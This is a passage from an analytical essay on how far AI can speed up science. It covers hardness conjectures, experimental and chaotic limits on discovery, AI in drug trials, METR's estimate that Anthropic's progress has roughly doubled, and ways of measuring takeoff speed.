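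Even if both proofs are correct, they may have no practical use. A method that takes 2^(1,000√n) steps, for example, scales better than one that takes 2^n, but it is faster only when n is more than a million. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, puts the threshold for Anthropic's method at 10^10,000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So a hardness conjecture can be false without making any problem people care about easier, just as an NP-hard problem can be easy in the cases they care about.

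Still, most experts had believed the exponential time hypothesis, and no one has proved that P differs from NP either. If the disproof holds up, it is a reason to be somewhat less confident in other conjectures of this kind, including those that encryption relies on, but not in proven results such as Turing's.

AI has also produced evidence on the other side. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this would mean certain formulas will always be hard to compute with ordinary arithmetic, although it would not settle P versus NP. Three independent programs had checked Anthropic's proof, but there was not yet a public record of a full review by mathematicians.

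The next day OpenAI published a claim about matrix multiplication, which affects AI more directly. With the standard method, doubling the width and height of the matrices makes the work eight times greater. OpenAI claims to have found a method that makes it only about 4.8 times greater, and to have proved that no method using ordinary arithmetic can do better for very large matrices. Root.cz cautions that the practical benefit depends on how well engineers implement the method on real hardware. If the proof is right, a superintelligence could still build faster chips or design networks that need fewer multiplications, but it could not improve on that rate of growth.

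## Which discoveries must wait for experiments

A Sudoku puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so enough computation will always produce the answer. For many scientific questions, however, several theories fit everything people know so far, and even the cleverest reasoner would need a new observation to choose between them. This difficulty is called empirical hardness.

Suppose an instrument has recorded the values 1, 2 and 4. The next value will be 8 if each value is double the last, or 7 if the steps between values grow by one each time. Both rules fit the record. Someone who knows that the instrument is counting bacteria may reasonably bet on 8, but has to take the fourth reading to find out.

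Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose 1,000 theories fit the facts, one of them is true, and every experiment gives a yes-or-no result. Testing one theory at a time may take 999 experiments, but a researcher who can always find an experiment that splits the remaining theories in half needs only ten, because ten yes-or-no results have 1,024 possible combinations. Nine results have only 512, so nine experiments could not guarantee an answer. A richer result, such as a microscope image, can rule out more theories at once, so better instruments lower the minimum, though never to zero.

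### How much faster thinking helps

Suppose a discovery takes ten rounds of research, each depending on the result of the last. In each round, researchers think for nine months and then run an experiment for three, so the discovery takes 120 months. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the experiments would still take 30 months. Speeding up the discovery more than fourfold would require changing the experiments.

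But a very intelligent system probably would change them. If it designed experiments that were twice as informative and so needed only five rounds, the discovery would take 15 months.

It could also run experiments in parallel. Suppose each experiment gives a yes or a no, which determines what to test next. A laboratory could run the first experiment and both possible second experiments at the same time, finishing two rounds in three months by running three experiments instead of two. All ten rounds would again take 15 months. To finish all ten in three months, it would have to run 1,023 experiments at once, only ten of which would turn out to matter. A system that could guess most results correctly could skip most of these experiments, because it could tell which were unlikely to be needed. Experiments can't run in parallel, though, when the second uses something the first produces, such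 as a new strain of mice.

Simulation can replace some experiments. If the system could simulate three of the five remaining rounds, the other two would take six months, 20 times faster than the original ten years. However, a simulation can only work out the consequences of what people already know. Biologists can use AlphaFold to skip many measurements of protein shapes because it was trained on shapes they had already measured.

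The gain also depends on how much of the research time is spent waiting for experiments. If each round took eleven months of thinking and one month of experiment, instant thinking would make research 12 times faster. With three months of thinking and nine of experiment, it would be only a third faster. Better software and more chips can shorten experiments in AI research, because those experiments are computations, but they don't make a cell culture grow faster.

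### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some questions stay hard even with excellent instruments. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a roughly constant factor in each interval of time, so in the earlier weather example, measuring a thousand times more precisely added only ten days to the forecast.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Heninger (2023) imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disk's curved edge at slightly different angles, so they are at least five times as far apart when they reach the next disk. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to decide whether the ball hits or misses the next disk.

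A pinball launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let us predict about three bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, would add fewer than nine more. Quantum mechanics prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. More intelligence would not help, because the rules of the game are simple geometry.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue more generally that chaos limits some abilities, even for a system with unlimited computing power. Their argument is sound for prediction, but prediction is often only a means to something else. A farmer who can't predict next month's rainfall, for example, can still install irrigation. Heninger observes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming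 for a ramp that scores points and returns it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly suggested asking such a system for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

Constant correction can also replace long-range prediction. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, errors would never have time to build up. Chaos therefore limits what a superintelligence could foresee much more than what it could achieve. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* applies the same argument to whether such a system could outsmart people.

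### Whether AI extends weather forecasts

Weather is the best-known chaotic system, and meteorologists have long thought it can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead. AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many measures within that period. Two recent studies bear on whether AI could forecast further ahead.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used an AI weather model called GraphCast. They ran forecasts from past dates, compared them with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Across 732 forecasts for 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted using 32 days of later weather, remained useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of starting conditions. So some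 starting conditions consistent with what people knew on the day led to good forecasts for almost a month.

But Vonich and Hakim found those starting conditions by using the weather they were trying to predict, and they don't yet know how to find them in real time. Some of the adjustments also seem to have made up for faults in GraphCast. The same starting conditions reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another AI model, Pangu-Weather.

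Vonich and Hakim still think the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks, because tiny errors may have little effect on large weather patterns. AI weather models seem to fit this idea. They are chaotic, but they lack the strict "butterfly effect," in which the smallest errors grow fastest and soon spoil the whole forecast.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, that the models' training data leave out small, fast processes. The researchers tested this on a simplified system of equations that has a butterfly effect, in which 8 large, slow variables interact with 256 small, fast ones. AI models trained only on the large variables, at widely spaced times, missed the effect but made good forecasts. Models trained on the full data showed something very like the effect, but their forecasts were about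 seven times worse. Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time did so for only 2.0.

An AI model can lack a butterfly effect that the real system has, so we can infer little about the atmosphere from its absence in GraphCast. The two-week limit may be wrong, but no real forecast of this kind has exceeded it. An earlier study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that starting conditions ten times more accurate would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to only about 15 days.

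Weather forecasting also shows how badly people can overestimate the data a problem requires. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records. Current AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that looks for a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns and can apply what they learn from one region to another.

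### What AI has shortened in medicine

Medicine is an important test because many hopes for AI involve curing disease, and a new drug has to go through trials in people. The table gives figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
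| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares together shows that only 6% or 7% of drugs get through all three phases. Cancer drugs do worse. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a success rate below 5% and an average of 10.8 years for the three phases.

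The clearest example of what AI can speed up is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the work from choosing the protein to refining the molecule took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years.

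Trials in people began in 2021, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions". If the drug succeeds, it will have spent eight or nine years in trials and review. AI would then have shortened the whole process from about 13 years to about ten. Making the discovery stage instant would save only another 18 months.

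AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the most widely cited count, by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 but only 4 of 10 passed phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that this is because phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, and AI has not made that biological question much easier to answer.

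That explanation fits the idea of empirical hardness well, but the samples are too small to confirm it. With 4 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true phase 2 rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI might have doubled the usual rate or halved it. Even the phase 1 interval extends down to 68%, which is no better than the FDA's usual figure. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely whoever designs the drug.

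Individual results are mixed too. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified with AI, did not get past an early trial. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

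Better predictions could transform medicine even if trials took just as long. At a success rate of 6% or 7%, companies test about 15 drugs in people for each one that reaches the end of phase 3. If AI could tell in advance which would fail, the same hospitals and patients could test far more of the drugs that work. A patient waiting for one drug would wait just as long, but new treatments for many diseases could arrive together.

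### The enzyme system and automated laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a CRISPR-like arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, with a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside two genes.

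Anthropic calls the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that biologists already knew about the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the second gene's protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

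A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude found the system independently. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), its members say they had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing and had shared their findings with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in the group, says he found the enzymes in 2022 and later uploaded drafts of his thesis and a paper about them. He worries that Anthropic used these drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

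The case is good evidence that AI can enormously speed up the analysis of existing data, unless Claude learned from the drafts, in which case the 21 hours are a poor measure of how quickly AI can make such a discovery. Mestre says that his group used data from the same 2022 experiment as Anthropic's agents, so some of the crucial evidence had been available for four years. As with CRISPR, part of the delay was because too few people were looking in the right place. Finding out what ART does, however, requires new experiments.

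Human scientists carried out all the experiments on ART, so this case is not evidence about automated laboratories, where robots do the physical work. The Insider reports that Anthropic is also studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with very little human help. Robots could work overnight, run many experiments in parallel and start new ones as soon as earlier results came in.

How much time that would save depends on how much of each experiment is handling and how much is waiting. In the example of ten rounds, suppose each three-month experiment takes one month of handling samples and two months of waiting for cells to grow. With instant thinking and instant handling, the discovery would take 20 months instead of 30. Robots would help much more in chemistry, where many reactions finish within hours and preparation takes most of the time.

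### Natural and institutional delays

Some experiments are slow because living things take time to grow and age. Certain bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years and a person for decades. Researchers can save time by studying organisms that grow and age faster, but a treatment that works in mice often fails in people, so it eventually has to be tested on people.

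Ageing is an extreme case. The direct way to show that a drug lengthens human life is to give it to some people and see whether they outlive others, which could take decades. "Ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body, may offer a quicker test. Insilico Medicine says that the drug rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six of them. But researchers would first have to show that lowering a clock's reading makes people live longer, which requires the same kind of long study. After that, they could test later drugs much faster, at least those that work in a similar way.

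The speed of a disease also affects how long a trial must last. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will treat patients for 52 weeks and measure how quickly they lose lung capacity. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports a target of 320 patients at 47 centres in China. An earlier trial with 71 patients lasted 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 in those on a placebo, but a small, short trial cannot show whether such a benefit lasts.

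Enrolling more patients can partly make up for a shorter trial. Suppose the difference between the drug and the placebo grows steadily over time, while the random variation between patients stays the same. Halving the trial's length halves the difference, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients. Cutting the trial from 52 weeks to 13 would therefore take 16 times as many, or 5,120 instead of 320. Finding that many people with an uncommon disease might take longer than the 39 weeks saved, and the trial would miss side effects that appear only after several months.

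Other delays come from rules and institutions. The two rentosertib trials that test whether the drug works involve a total of 64 weeks of treatment, but the whole programme will take eight or nine years. Most of the remaining time goes on tasks such as recruiting patients, arranging funding, preparing the next phase and waiting for regulators. In principle, people could shorten much of this. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from design to emergency authorisation in less than a year, partly by overlapping the phases and manufacturing doses before they had the results. They also had advantages that a drug for lung scarring would lack, including huge budgets, tens of thousands of volunteers and a virus that spread so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare.

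Some institutional delays also protect people. Testing a drug on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands limits the harm if the drug is dangerous. AI that reliably predicted side effects would weaken the case for such caution, but regulators could trust its predictions only after comparing many of them with real trial results.

Even a proven discovery has to spread before it changes much. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues on more than four decades of data from American companies. Fort and colleagues found that companies now get, if anything, more ideas for each dollar they spend on research, contrary to Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Growth has been weak because of trends that affect all companies, whether or not they have new ideas. Economic Innovation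 Group suggests that these trends include the slower spread of ideas between companies, slower growth in the workforce, and regulation and lobbying that protect large companies, but Fort and colleagues did not test these explanations. If these explanations are right, a large increase in discoveries from AI would raise growth less than standard economic models predict, even where nobody has to wait for an experiment.

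## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

AI experiments run on computers, so they avoid most of the delays that slow medical research. If AI can greatly speed up any science, the effect should appear first in AI research. The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to.

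### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and their assessment came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

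The team saw far more than outsiders usually do. Its list of data, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, and records of efficiency gains at each stage of training. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal and state its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that readers now have to trust its judgement more than they should.

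The main remaining evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval because METR also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

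The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. The team warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

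### A steeper line or a single jump

METR's result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models.

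Other choices affect the estimate more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. One explanation that Bot Mutiny reports is that Anthropic's early models were better than their scores suggested, so part of the later rise is not real. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison.

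Toby Ord offers a different reason for a figure of about 1.4. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports his point that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and a much larger model adds a single jump of 10, it gains 25 points that year and its progress looks 1.7 times as fast. The following year, it gains only 15 again.

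dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the line after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone does not fit well. The post also notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. They may be versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

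Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made the team take the doubling more seriously. Nobody outside can check this, but the team had not expected a large acceleration, so it probably did not read one into ambiguous data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data, but ended up convinced. Anthropic's progress has therefore probably sped up, though possibly by much less than a factor of two.

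### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. With the same 80% share, the multiple would be only about 1.2 if the pace had risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it had risen to 3.

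METR is confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have grown. A company that multiplies its chips by the same factor every year gets steady progress from them, and the assessment found progress beyond that. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without new chips, which is a much harder test.

The timing also points to AI, since the speed-up began in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. In the interviews, Anthropic's researchers described new ways of working that this made possible. One said that people had found very promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This resembles Patel's prediction that AI would speed up research by working through many unglamorous ideas, except that people still supply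 the ideas.

However, many things changed at AI companies in late 2025, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration then. According to Rodriguez, METR believes that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it lasted. The history of OpenAI's models gives some reason to doubt this view.

### Why the public index looks steady

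Epoch AI's public index tracks the best score any company's model has reached. The rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and has been steady since, at about 14 points a year. If AI had begun to speed up research across the whole industry in late 2025, the rate should have risen again.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) that OpenAI got a year earlier. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Progress in Anthropic's models also accelerated once, by a similar factor, but not until late 2025.

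This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation. OpenAI's faster progress continued after 2024, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were not good enough then. A change in training methods can therefore double a company's pace for a long time, so the persistence of Anthropic's speed-up is weak evidence that AI caused it. The redacted data on reinforcement learning might show which explanation is right, but nostalgebraist had to rely on public scores.

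A steady public index does not rule out that one company has accelerated, either. Suppose the leading company gains 14 points a year, and a rival that is 10 points behind starts gaining 28. The rival needs almost nine months to catch up, and until then the index keeps rising at 14 points a year. If the rival doesn't release its best models, the change takes even longer to appear. But Anthropic's public models have since reached the frontier, so if the company keeps up its new pace and releases the results, the index should soon rise faster.

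AI's contribution can also grow while the pace of progress stays steady. Semiconductor companies needed more and more researchers to maintain the same pace. If AI research has been getting harder in the same way, AI assistance may have prevented a slowdown. The index measures only actual progress, so it can't show how fast progress would have been without AI.

Tests are becoming less useful for answering these questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity instead, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It published how its own models' perplexity has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. This would avoid the problem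 of tests becoming too easy, but Lambert's objection applies, since a model that predicts text better is not always more useful.

### Productivity, code, automation and progress

Anthropic has also shared several figures about the work its staff and models do. They are much more dramatic than the doubling in METR's assessment, mainly because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
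|---|---|---|
| Individual productivity | Staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive in October 2026 | Whether the company as a whole gets results sooner |
| Volume of code | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Whether the code is good or necessary |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | How much the rest of the work holds up progress |
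| Pace of capability gains | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | Tasks that are hard to check |

The 12-fold figure is the average answer from users of Anthropic's most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that it is twice the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

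People also find it hard to judge what they would have done without AI. A researcher who asks Claude for ten charts may count all ten as extra output, even though she would have made only the two most useful by hand. She has five times as many charts but may have learned hardly anything more.

The volume of code has a similar problem. In its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A long program that does the same job as a short one raises the count without improving any model. Claude writes much of the code being counted, while engineers direct and review it.

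Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the research, so this figure also depends on judgement. Even if it is correct, it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If that work had taken up 26% of the time in every project and Claude finished it instantly, projects would be about 1.35 times faster. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude also assists with the other 74%, or smaller if projects spend most of their time waiting for training runs.

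A company's staff can therefore become much more productive while its progress speeds up only slightly, for example because most of their new experiments have to wait for chips. Someone who believes the 12-fold figure has to explain why capabilities improved only about twice as fast. Taken at face value, the two figures would suggest quite a severe bottleneck. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, 12 times the labour speeds up research 3.5 times if ρ is 0, 2.4 times if it is −0.5 and 1.8 times if it is −1.

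The staff's answers and the AECI scores probably shouldn't be taken at face value together. Staff may overestimate their gains, and the October answers describe a model that had barely had time to affect its successors. AECI scores also depend on training compute, not only on research labour. Still, very large gains in individual productivity would be poor evidence for a runaway, because they would mean that companies were already losing most of the extra work before it reached the next model.

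### Research that is hard to check

METR's assessment does not establish how well AI does at the messier parts of research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads OpenAI's records of its own research tasks as showing that the models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. This task length grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's tests predicted.

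Naam thinks tests are misleading because their designers choose tasks that a computer can grade. Tasks in a laboratory have unclear goals and depend on what colleagues are doing. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, so his argument does not directly contradict METR's result.

A model with a short time horizon could still make its users much faster, even if it were almost useless on its own. Suppose AI attempts a task that takes a person 15 minutes, and the person needs two minutes to check the result. If the AI fails one time in five and the person then does the task by hand, the average time falls to five minutes, making the person three times as fast. But if the same AI had to complete an eight-hour project of 32 such tasks with nobody correcting its mistakes, and each attempt were independent, it would succeed less than once in a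 thousand tries.

In mathematics, tests may instead understate what AI can do. Rodriguez reports that METR has observed that AI's scores on mathematical tests have not been improving much faster than before, even though AI has started to solve some of the most famous open problems.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if two conditions hold. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or the company must expect it to be. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

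In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

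Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing in which the company says it has now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in a document about its newest public model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the earlier document is about a single model.

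Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to know exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

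The company has reasons both to overstate and to understate how fast it is progressing. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress, but its own policy requires stricter precautions if the pace is faster. An outside assessment is therefore valuable, even one with so much missing.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Anthropic could cross its threshold and still need people or new chips for its research to keep accelerating. METR learned that AI mainly assists researchers, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build the next model by itself but might be able to soon.

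Even if AI caused all of a doubling in the pace of progress, the feedback loop could still be much too weak to run away. Suppose Yudkowsky's *k* is ½, so that each improvement from people and new chips leads to half as much further improvement through better AI, which leads to a quarter as much, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so progress is twice as fast, but progress would gradually slow down if the company stopped hiring people and buying chips. In general, the loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1.

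METR's central estimates, with AI making progress about 1.7 times as fast, would give a *k* of 0.4, so the loop would need to be 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself. The range from 1.2 to 2.1 gives a *k* of about 0.2 to 0.5, so the loop would need to be roughly two to five times stronger. Only the top of that two-to-five range comes near Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

This calculation probably underestimates the feedback loop, since it assumes that every round of feedback has had its full effect. If only the first round has had time to take effect, the pace is 1 + *k*, and a 1.7-fold gain means *k* is about 0.7. *k* could also rise as AI takes over more of the work. But if reinforcement learning was the real cause of the speed-up, as nostalgebraist suspects, *k* could be close to zero.

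METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. The finding is good evidence that progress won't stall soon, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if research became ten times faster, because a company could double its pace without noticing a limit at four or six times its original pace.

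How the slope of the curve changes over the next few years should be more informative than the slope today. A single improvement in training methods would bend the line once and leave it straight afterward, and public scores for Anthropic's models look roughly like that so far. If AI were speeding up AI research in a self-sustaining loop, the line would keep getting steeper even without faster growth in staff and chips. One year of scores is too little to distinguish the two, because a pace that rose smoothly from 1.3 to 2.5 times the old rate during the year would also average 1.9.

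## What each position implies for takeoff speed

A person's view on the intelligence explosion doesn't settle how fast they should expect takeoff to be. A self-sustaining loop could take AI far beyond human abilities in a week or over several decades, and AI could become superhuman within a few years without such a loop. Forecasters also measure speed in different ways, so they may disagree about whether the same takeoff is fast or slow.

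### Three measures of speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. During a slow takeoff, governments could pass laws, see how they work and amend them. A fast one would be over before most people had heard of it, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. Most of the current dispute is about takeoffs that Bostrom would call moderate.

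In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At its present growth of about 3% a year, world output takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had. The underlying question is whether weaker AI will transform the economy before much stronger AI arrives, giving people some warning.

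Another measure is how many years of ordinary AI progress happen in one year. METR used it in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of what would happen if AI research sped up. METR later estimated that Anthropic is already progressing about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Forecasters can use this measure without waiting for economic statistics, but the result depends on which pace they treat as ordinary. If they use Anthropic's current pace, four years of progress at the old pace count as only two.

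### Why the economy may lag behind AI

Most companies may take years to reorganise around AI, as factory owners did with electricity. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) claims that even if AI stopped improving today, its effects would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. That is a guess, but a long delay would surprise few economists.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones give a deeper reason, often called the weak-link argument, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When tasks complement one another, the ones that improve least limit total output, however good people or machines become at the rest.

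Suppose the staff of a removal company spend half their time on quotes and scheduling and the other half carrying furniture. If AI does all the office work instantly and for free, the staff can spend all their time carrying, and the company can move at most twice as many households. If office work had taken 90% of their time, it could move at most ten times as many. In general, automating a share *s* of the work raises output by at most 1/(1 − *s*), as in Amdahl's law. Real economies are more flexible, because people can often switch to whatever has become cheap. But as long as the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, unlimited ability at some of them brings only a finite gain.

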